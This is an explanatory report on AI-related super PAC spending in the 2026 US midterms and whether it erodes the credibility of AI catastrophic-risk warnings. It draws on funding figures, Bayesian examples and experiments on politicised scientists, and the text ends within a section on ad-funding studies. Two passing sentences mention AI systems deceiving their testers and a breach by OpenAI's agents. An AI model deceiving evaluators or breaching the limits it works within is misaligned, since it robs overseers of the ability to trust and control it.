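# Whether electoral spending erodes the credibility of AI catastrophic-risk warnings

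## What election money has been spent over AI, and what is the worry about it?

In the US congressional midterms of November 2026, two rival networks of political committees paid for ads supporting or opposing candidates based on what they might do about artificial intelligence. The larger network gets money from investors and executives who want light federal rules on AI. The smaller one favours stronger safeguards, and its known donors include the AI company Anthropic and several AI safety researchers. Some of these donors belong to circles that have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics, including some who share that fear, argue that such warnings lose credibility once the people giving them start spending on elections. Defenders reply that staying out would leave the industry's spending unopposed.

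A catastrophic-risk warning is a public claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. University researchers, nonprofits and staff at the companies that build the most capable systems all issue such warnings. In the best-known example, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The idea is now familiar enough that *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study of political money by the Campaign Legal Center, an election-law nonprofit, mentions in passing that some insiders see a "non-remote possibility of the destruction of humankind".

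Few listeners can test a claim like this for themselves, so they have to judge it by source credibility, which is how far they think the speaker knows the truth and is telling it. Company staff earn their living from the technology they call dangerous, so their warnings can look like candour or salesmanship.

### How money reaches an American race

Donors who want to influence a congressional race can give money in several ways, which differ in how much they may give and who finds out about it.

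Hard money is a donation made directly to a candidate's campaign. Federal law limits its size, and the campaign has to list its donors publicly. The Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* lists a limit of $3,500 per election for one person's donations to a candidate. The primary and the general election count separately, so the usual maximum is $7,000. An established political action committee (PAC), which pools donations from many people, can give a candidate $5,000 per election. Companies cannot give to federal candidates from their own funds.

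A super PAC, by contrast, may raise and spend unlimited sums to advocate for or against candidates, but it cannot coordinate with their campaigns or give them money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). The FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* also states the ban on giving. A super PAC must report its donors to the FEC by name. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend freely on elections if they act independently of candidates, and a lower court applied the same reasoning to committees that raise money for such spending. According to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, corporations have reported $1.58 billion of election spending since then, nearly a third of it on the 2026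 midterms.

A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit. It may do some election work so long as this is not its main activity, and it need not publish its donors. According to the news outlet NOTUS, it can run an "issue ad" that names a candidate and comments on the candidate's record on AI. If the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", NOTUS reports, the group only has to send the tax authorities one annual return with the total it raised. Election spending is usually called dark money when the public cannot trace its original donors.

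These routes can be combined, because a 501(c)(4) group may pass money on to a super PAC. Suppose someone gives $1 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, which forwards it to a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy. The super PAC's filing will list Public First Action as the donor, so a voter who reads it won't learn who gave the money to the nonprofit. At least $5.5 million took this path early in 2026, according to a calculation in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. None of it came from Anthropic, which had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. Nearly $10 million more went from the nonprofit to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

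The dispute over AI money is mainly American because these campaign spending rules are American. Canada, for example, bars companies from donating to federal parties and candidates and caps what outside groups may spend during a campaign. Britain also caps campaign spending by parties and outside groups, so a donor there who wanted to spend $12.5 million promoting a view of AI regulation would need a means other than campaign spending.

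### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in commitments in its launch release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The release named supporters including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The network is led by two strategists, Zac Moffatt, whose firm works for Republican politicians, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto has also long worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, whose 2024 campaign was the model for Leading the Future.

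In the release, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China pull ahead, and politicians who support them. In a statement to the *Wall Street Journal* that Fortune (2025) also carried, Moffatt and Vlasto described their opponents as "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". Fortune added that the network's position would mostly match that of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who has criticised "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect catastrophe. The network's main demand is preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

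Leading the Future's lead committee collects most of the network's money and passes it to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A late addition, Building the Future, backs candidates who support data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, for issue campaigns. The independent researcher Molly White tracks these committees on Tech Influence Watch, a website run by her newsletter Citation Needed. According to its page *Leading the Future*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in September 2025.

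Public First followed within months, founded by two former members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. According to a notice from the Institute for Family Studies, they presented it from the start as a counter to the industry's $100 million. Its parent body, the nonprofit Public First Action, has three super PACs: one also called Public First, Carson's Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Stewart's Defending Our Values for Republicans. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a donor of $1 million to the super PACs. Three Anthropic researchers, Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec and Jan Leike, gave about $1.9 million between them.

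The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising might suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents, though it fought a legislator who had pushed for a stricter version. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". The networks disagree about how much protection a federal law must contain before it may replace the states' laws.

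Public First says little about catastrophe when it describes itself. Its stated mission is to educate Americans about AI and advance safeguards. When the group announced its fundraising total in June, Stewart spoke of children, workers and keeping advanced technology from China (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). The spending is linked to catastrophic-risk warnings mostly through the group's donors, some of whom work on AI safety for a living. The credibility at stake is therefore largely that of the donors, who are not named in the ads.

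Both networks have a separate arm for each party so that they can address its voters in their own terms. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while an ad in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

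Several smaller groups are also active, including Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded and tech workers donate to; You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started; Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI; and Meta-funded committees that focus on state politics in Texas and California. People worried about catastrophe had also tried to influence elections in 2022, when the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a super PAC that campaigned on pandemic prevention.

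### How much money

Published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars because they count different things. The widest count of money spent on congressional races comes from Tech Influence Watch. Its *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) uses federal filings up to election day and puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) covers the two big networks and gives a separate figure for the primaries. Totals for money raised are less precise. A total announced by the group itself, such as the one Leading the Future gave in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), includes money from affiliates that do not report to the election commission and may include pledges.

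| What the figure covers | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by Leading the Future and affiliates, own total | April 2026 | over $140 million | Axios |
| Raised by Leading the Future's super PACs, from filings | late 2026 | $80.8 million | Citation Needed |
| Raised by Public First Action, own total | June 2026 | $80 million | CNBC |
| Given by AI companies and leaders to super PACs and nonprofits | September 2026 | over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
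| Spent by both networks in primaries | October 2026 | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Spent by Leading the Future in 50 races | late 2026 | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| Spent by Public First in 14 races | October 2026 or earlier | $23.3 million | Citation Needed |
| Spent by all AI super PACs on 68 seats | 3 November 2026 | $79 million | White |

The industry's financial lead over the safety side is clearer in money raised than in money spent. If Leading the Future's committees spent $37.6 million, about $41 million of White's $79 million came from Public First and the smaller groups. The comparison is rough because not all of the smaller groups share Public First's aims, but the industry's network probably did not outspend its opponents by much in races for Congress, if it outspent them at all. The network still had just over $20 million in the bank afterwards, according to Stan (2026),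 in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

White's total also leans towards Democrats, with $50.2 million spent to their benefit and $28.8 million to Republicans'. Most of the difference comes from one Democratic primary in New York, where the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate. White's method counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats. Without that race, roughly $29 million was spent to the benefit of each party.

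These sums are modest compared with spending on American elections as a whole. The 2026 midterms were projected to cost nearly $12 billion (International Business Times, *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion*, 2026), and outside groups had spent $4.0 billion on House and Senate races by 13 November (PaidForPolitics, *2026 races*, 2026). AI super PACs therefore supplied about 2% of the outside money, less than half of what the cryptocurrency industry spent. But their share of spending may understate their influence. White told NPR that a major purpose of the spending is to send a message to other candidates, who will see what happens to a colleague who takes a position on AI (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

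### What the dispute is about

The worry involves four claims. Critics tend to mix several of them together, and defenders tend to answer whichever is easiest. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and each could hold for voters but not for lawmakers or experts.

One worry is that election spending makes the warnings look self-interested. A listener who learns that AI researchers and an AI company pay for campaign advertising may decide that they are after influence or market share, and discount what they say about extinction. White, in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, accuses both camps of presenting "self-serving lobbying as principled advocacy". Because the worry is about how the warning looks, the damage would be the same even if the donors are sincere and the warning is correct.

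Another worry is that election money causes partisan sorting, in which supporters of each party come to hold opposite views on a question. Critics usually have the example of climate change in mind. If voters begin to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans may reject the warning without weighing it, even if they would otherwise have trusted the scientists. The paired arms should guard against this, but it is uncertain whether they do, since the most expensive fight took place inside one party.

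Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated firm or industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A person could believe this is happening with AI and still fully accept the catastrophic-risk warning. Long before the super PACs existed, sceptics suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to get regulations that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. Money from Anthropic and its staff gives these sceptics something concrete to cite, and White argues that efforts like Public First's often "serve to disadvantage competitors rather than protect the public".

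Defenders of the spending also argue that if people who fear a catastrophe abstain, they hand elections to the industry. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, told Transformer that money from OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz had prompted his gift: "I want to counteract as much of that as I can." Someone can support this kind of counterspending and still accept that it damages credibility. Cohen's argument rests only on the premise that a believable warning is of little use if members of Congress are afraid to act on it.

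## How could spending on elections change whether a warning is believed?

Cohen's argument works only if the warning is still believable after the money is spent. A campaign donation is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, so it can weaken a warning only by changing what listeners think of the person giving the warning. The size of this effect depends on what they think the donation reveals about that person.

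Research on persuasion usually divides source credibility into competence (perceived knowledge), integrity and goodwill towards the audience. The last two together come close to perceived honesty. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, used this division in a US survey of 927 people about scientists who study extreme heat and a disease that spreads from animals through food. They sorted respondents into five groups, from enthusiasts to people estranged from science, and all five rated the scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill.

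The survey did not cover AI, but if people see AI researchers in the same way, election spending would damage the part of their credibility that is already weakest. Listeners might well conclude from a donation that an Anthropic researcher has a reason to exaggerate, though few would conclude that the researcher knows less about AI than they had thought.

### When a listener has reason to believe a stranger

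In *The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of slides on the 1998 book he wrote with Mathew McCubbins, the political scientist Arthur Lupia (2004) models a speaker who tells a listener that one option is better or worse than another. The speaker may lie, and the listener does not know whether the speaker has useful information or whether they both want the same outcome.

A listener with nothing else to go on should follow the advice only if she thinks the speaker might be informed and more likely than not shares her interests. An informed speaker tells her the truth if their interests agree and lies if they conflict. At even odds, the advice is as likely to mislead her as to help her, so she ignores it. Because her decision depends on what she perceives, a scientist who does share the public's interests will still fail to persuade people who think otherwise.

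Three outside forces can make up for missing trust: penalties for lying, verification, and effort that visibly takes the speaker time or money. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers can cross-examine those witnesses and courts can punish perjury. Catastrophic-risk warnings get little help of this kind. Nobody fines forecasters for predicting an extinction that doesn't happen, and a warning would be fully confirmed only when it was too late to act on it. Researchers can show, for example, that a current system deceives its testers, but listeners still have to take their word for what this implies about later systems.

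That leaves costly effort. Paying for a campaign takes effort and money, so defenders can present it as proof of conviction. Whether a listener should accept it as proof depends on who else would be willing to pay.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI is serious, and is 80% sure that the source of a warning is sincere. A sincere source has an 80% chance of warning if the risk is serious and a 10% chance if it is not, since even honest experts raise false alarms. A self-interested source gains from the warning and has an 80% chance of giving it either way. These numbers are made up for illustration.

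If the risk is serious, the listener should expect a warning with probability 0.8 from either kind of source. If it is not, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the listener's belief after hearing the warning:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.24) ≈ 0.59

The warning has nearly doubled the listener's belief, from 30% to about 59%.

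Now the listener learns that the source has paid for election campaigns, and thinks self-interested people are twice as likely as sincere ones to do this. The odds that the source is sincere fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so trust drops from 80% to 67%. The probability that the source would warn about a risk that is not serious rises to 0.33, so the same warning raises the listener's belief that the risk is serious to only about 51%.

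The result changes with the listener's view of the people who fund campaigns:

| Who the listener thinks is likelier to fund campaigns | Trust in the source's sincerity after seeing the spending | Belief in a serious risk after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere people, twice as likely | 89% | 66% |
| Both equally likely | 80% | 59% |
| Self-interested people, twice as likely | 67% | 51% |
| Self-interested people, ten times as likely | 29% | 36% |

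If people who sincerely believe a warning spend on elections as readily as people who give it out of self-interest, a listener learns nothing about sincerity from the spending and has no reason to react to it. If sincere people spend more readily, the spending makes the warning more believable because it is a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because insincere people are less willing to pay for it.

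Even complete distrust of the source does not lower belief below the original 30%. A listener who is certain that the source would have warned in any case has learned nothing from the warning and should go back to 30%. It is a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because an AI company paid for a campaign. That would follow only if the source were more likely to warn when the risk was not serious, and it is hard to see why a self-interested source would be.

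Total confidence in the source's sincerity would raise belief in the warning to at most 77%, because sincere people can be wrong. To raise it further, the source has to seem better informed, which no donation or sacrifice can achieve.

The warning itself also lowers trust in its source, even if nobody spends anything on elections. In the example, the listener should lower the probability that the source is sincere from 80% to 61%, because interested sources warn more often overall. If the listener had initially put the risk at only 5%, the probability of sincerity would fall to 40%. People who think the danger is far-fetched will therefore tend to suspect the motives of anyone who warns of it, and some of the suspicion that critics blame on election money would exist without that money.

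### Employees, companies and outsiders

The example depends on whether sincere or self-interested people are more willing to pay for campaigns. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, the biggest donors on the other side, all have large financial stakes in AI, so a voter who follows campaign finance has good reason to think that people with something to gain will pay. The voter can't tell from the size of a donation whether the donor is sincere, because a large sum may be a sacrifice or an investment.

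Electoral spending can easily be an investment for a company. A company that obtains a favourable law keeps all of its own gain, and the price is small compared with its other spending. Anthropic, for example, raised more than $80 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A purely self-interested company would therefore spend about as readily as a sincere one, and perhaps more so. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it supports a group that wants rules for companies like Anthropic, while a company that cared only about profit would have joined the other side. This is a good argument unless the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, as those who accuse it of regulatory capture claim.

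Employees' donations are harder to interpret. Before Public First began work, Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* relayed a report that some of its money would probably come from Anthropic's executives and employees but not from the company. The company later gave as well, which makes it harder for outsiders to separate the employees' motives from the company's, though their incentives differ. If a researcher who owns one ten-thousandth of the company gives $600,000, the gift would have to raise the company's value by $6 billion for the researcher to recover the money. A selfish employee would do better to keep the money and let others pay, so a large personal gift is some evidence of conviction. But few listeners will work this out. Most will notice only that people with shares in an AI company are funding candidates who want to regulate AI.

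The case for treating a donation as a costly signal is strongest when the donor owns no AI shares and so cannot hope for such a return. This rules out the motive that critics mention most, but the donation still does not prove that the donor's estimate of the risk is honest, because the donor might be giving to gain influence or out of loyalty to a party.

But it is difficult to prove that one has no stake. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz has since called on Anthropic to slow down.

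Giving up the personal profit did not satisfy Kevin Bass (2026). In a post on X, he argued that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the shares, that they had grown from $500 million to $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that every group that relies on its grants now depends on Anthropic's success. Moskovitz is also one of the country's largest donors to the Democrats, which gives Republicans a separate reason for doubt.

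### Giving something up

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, is the best-known recent example of someone who warned about AI and lost money instead of spending it. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt," as reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

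Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

Giving up shares has an advantage over a donation as a signal, because the person gets nothing in return. A donor may get a friendlier Congress, whereas someone who only wanted to get rich from Anthropic would have stayed another two months. If the listener in the example thinks sincere people are five times as likely as self-interested ones to make such a sacrifice, their trust rises from 80% to 95% and the warning raises their belief to 72%, close to the ceiling.

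Coxon's sacrifice was incomplete, because he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anyone who thinks talk of doom inflates the value of the whole industry can say he still benefits, although the shares would presumably lose value if governments acted on his warning.

Other critics object on grounds other than money. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but tells readers to discount his story because of his earlier links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long paid for work on AI risk. Goertzel says Coxon was a committed believer before he ever worked on a large AI model, and timed his exit for effect. Giving up shares doesn't answer this charge, since a committed believer would give them up gladly. Goertzel is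 questioning Coxon's judgement, which is part of perceived knowledge, and a costly signal affects only perceived honesty.

The timing suggests that Coxon's sacrifice doesn't explain the enormous response to his post. The post had already passed 115 million views when Axios published the news about his shares, so most of its readers can't have known what he had given up. Earlier resignations had drawn far less notice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for the post in which Jan Leike, later a donor to Public First's super PACs, explained why he was leaving OpenAI in 2024. A similar post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million.

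Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also warns that an idea can come to seem plausible merely because people keep encountering it, so audience size doesn't show how many people were persuaded.

### Voters, lawmakers, journalists and scientists

Each audience knows different things about the spending and has different means of checking a warning.

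Voters have the least information to judge by. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) describes most Americans as knowing scientists only through the media, so their impressions of scientists' motives and politics are likely to be superficial. A donation could easily change such an impression, but only if voters hear of it, and the ads do not name the donors. If only one listener in ten learned of the spending in the example above, average belief would fall by less than one percentage point. A news story or an opponent's ad could quickly raise the proportion who know. Lupia recommends making it easier for voters to "follow the money", because donors' names help people judge whose interests a message serves. The same information would also expose warners who own AI shares.

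Lawmakers usually know who is paying, since their careers may depend on it, and they can check what they hear. In a 1993 paper on lobbying, the economist Eric Rasmusen modeled a politician who may investigate a lobbyist's information before deciding. Lying is wasted effort if the politician investigates, so the threat of a check keeps the lobbyist honest even if the politician does not trust him. But checking takes time that politicians would rather save, and Lupia observes that most legislators rely on shortcuts for most bills. Checking also works less well for forecasts about AI than for claims about present facts.

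Money can also change how a lawmaker votes without changing what the lawmaker believes. A representative who fears an attack ad may oppose a safety bill while privately accepting the warning, so votes in Congress are poor evidence of whether lawmakers believe it. Public statements are slightly better evidence. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. By then both networks had spent tens of millions of dollars in the primaries, and this had not stopped a prominent conservative from taking up the warning.

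Journalists read campaign filings and look for conflicts of interest, as Axios did when it ran a separate story about Coxon's shares. Journalists are a small group, but most voters who hear about the donors will hear about them from the press, so a journalist's suspicion can reach many people.

Scientists who work on AI have the least need to trust a speaker because they can examine the evidence themselves, and many had formed their views before the spending began. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander adds that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

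Both facts are evidence against the idea that commercial interest produced the warnings, so a listener who knew them would have reason to start with more trust. They can't show how election spending has since affected expert opinion, because both predate the two networks.

### Whether distrust spreads to researchers who gave nothing

In principle, researchers who stay out of elections should gain credibility from other people's spending. If a listener is 80% confident that a researcher is sincere, and thinks that 20% of sincere people and 40% of self-interested people fund campaigns, then learning that the researcher doesn't fund them raises that confidence to 84%. This works only if the listener notices who has abstained and judges each person separately.

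Spending could do much more damage if the listener does not judge each speaker separately. Suppose the listener whose belief stood at 51% after a campaign donor's warning hears the same warning from a researcher who gave nothing. If the listener is 80% sure that the researcher is sincere, and judges this independently of the donor's sincerity, belief rises to about 77%. If the listener decides that the two belong to one network, so that either both are sincere or neither is, belief reaches only about 55%, because the second warning adds little to the first. The catastrophic-risk warning is persuasive largely because many people seem to have reached it on their own, so this kind of distrust could reduce belief by far more than the eight points that the donor lost by spending.

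Some critics already treat the field as one network. Their main target is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, Amodei named METR as the sort of outside evaluator that companies should let in. Bass calls METR financially dependent on Anthropic because its funders' grants are backed by Anthropic shares, and makes the same charge against the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and compares its members to the researchers who studied disinformation on social media.

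Gyges (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under the legal standard for accountants.

These complaints concern grants, friendships and ideology, so an evaluator who refused all contact with politics could still face every one of them. Election spending is not needed to explain why people distrust researchers who donated nothing, but it may add to that distrust by giving critics another link between those researchers and the donors.

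A safety researcher can easily decline to fund a candidate, but may find it much harder to pay for research with money that has no connection to the AI industry. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker financed by Moskovitz and Tuna. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

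## What do experiments show about experts and advocates who take sides in politics?

The listener in the worked example followed a formula with invented numbers. Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how much less real people trust an expert who takes sides. None of the experiments below involved AI or a scientist who was said to have paid for campaign ads, so each resembles the AI dispute only in part.

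### Endorsing a candidate

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In summer 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults and showed a random half a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new page design. Both groups then answered questions about *Nature*, scientists and the candidates, and could ask for an article from *Nature* on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants.

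The table shows how much the endorsement changed each answer, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move a typical respondent from the middle of the group to around the 20th percentile. A dagger marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Answer | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85† | +0.11† |
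| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63† | +0.05 |
| Asked for *Nature*'s vaccine article | −0.29† | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13† | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16† | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Biden would have handled Covid better than Trump in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement lost a great deal of trust in the journal, while Biden supporters gained very little. Among Trump supporters who had read about the page design, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines. Reading about the endorsement instead cut this by 14 percentage points, even though the Delta variant was spreading at the time. The endorsement barely changed opinions of Biden and Trump, even on the pandemic, the editorial's main subject.

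Trust in the journal's knowledge fell more than trust in its impartiality, even though a person's choice of president reveals little about how much science they know. This may be because Trump supporters had less trust in the journal's impartiality to begin with. AI researchers who pay for campaigns could likewise lose some of their reputation for expertise, which ought to be the most secure part of their credibility.

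Belief in the journal's message held up much better than trust in the journal. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Reminding one group of the endorsement made no measurable difference to whether they believed in human-caused climate change. But most Americans had made up their minds about the climate long before, and a source has little influence over a settled opinion. Views about extinction from AI are newer and probably easier to shift, so this result is only mildly reassuring for AI safety donors.

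The endorsement reduced trust most among people who had not expected it. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had done so. If people react to AI money in the same way, a researcher known for staying out of politics stands to lose more trust from a first donation than an activist does. Later donations should reduce trust less, once the public expects them.

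It is less certain that distrust spreads to scientists who endorsed nobody. In Zhang's experiment, the drop in Trump supporters' trust in US scientists was 15% to 25% as large as the drop in their trust in *Nature*. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in the journal but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists in general.

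Newer experiments found wider damage. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 6,281 participants, on journals that took sides in the 2020 and 2024 elections. According to *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same text with excerpts from its endorsement. People who saw the excerpts trusted science as an institution less and were more likely to think that scientists' personal values shape their findings. Moderates as well as conservatives lost trust, while liberals hardly reacted. Writing in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, researchers who appear to have run the 2020 part of this work called the effects small.

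Distrust therefore seems to spread from famous journals to other scientists, but only weakly. Zhang cautions that it may not spread in the same way from less prominent bodies, because people may treat *Nature* as representative of science. By the same reasoning, a donation from Anthropic could reduce trust in other AI researchers more than one from a researcher few voters have heard of.

Pielke, who opposes partisan advocacy by scientific institutions, thinks individual scientists risk much less by taking sides. But Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found in *Politicized Scientists* that scientists who express political opinions still lose some credibility. The researchers asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political opinions based on real tweets, and got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with 2,000 other people. The next table compares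 each type of scientist with a politically neutral one.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility | Public's willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

The ratings behind these averages differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, many of them liberals. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones, but Democratic scientists only 5% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Journalists might therefore be more suspicious of AI safety donors who support Republicans than of those who support Democrats.

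Each scientist in these profiles leaned towards one party at most. Public First supports candidates of both parties, and voters could take this for neutrality or could notice only the money that went to the party they oppose. Federal records show that in recent years less than 10% of scientists' donations to candidates and parties have gone to Republicans, so a listener who hears that an AI researcher has donated may assume that the money went to Democrats.

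Scientists seem to overestimate how much taking sides in politics damages their credibility. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the loss measured in their experiment, and the scientists expected a larger one. People in AI safety who fear for their field's reputation may be making the same mistake.

### Recommending a policy

Scientists can also support a law without supporting a candidate, and this usually does little harm to their credibility. In a 2014 experiment, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate expert. In some versions he only described evidence. In others he called for action on climate change, or for a particular measure such as cutting carbon emissions from coal power plants. A co-author reported in The Conversation that his credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear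 power plants. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, described that effect as slight.

Participants saw all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if he had backed a candidate. Conservatives also found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything, so some of the distrust that researchers meet after speaking out was there before they spoke.

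Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, varied both the topic and the policy. They asked 2,453 Americans to read a newspaper article in which a scientist described a danger and, in some versions, proposed a law to reduce it. Proposing compulsory yearly flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, according to the study's *Correction* (2019). Proposing a controversial law on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points. On climate change, proposing a controversial law made almost no difference, while proposing an uncontroversial one increased credibility.

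The loss over flu shots is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to *Nature*'s average loss across Trump and Biden supporters combined. Advocating an unpopular policy can therefore damage a scientist's credibility about as much as an endorsement. An AI researcher who wants companies to report safety incidents is asking for something that even the industry's network has accepted in New York. A researcher who wants governments to halt AI development might meet the same resistance as the flu proposal did.

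*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, also found that in most countries a majority want scientists to be more involved in society and policymaking. But advising on a law is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote, and Zhang thinks this explains why *Nature* lost so much more than Wilson did. People who want scientists to advise governments may still object to scientists paying for attack ads.

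### Learning who paid for an ad

Several experiments have tested how viewers respond when they learn who funds an ad. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from an unfamiliar group. Those who also saw information about the group's donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate. According to Raw Story (2013), a news article about the group's secrecy weakened the ad even more than the names of its top donors did.

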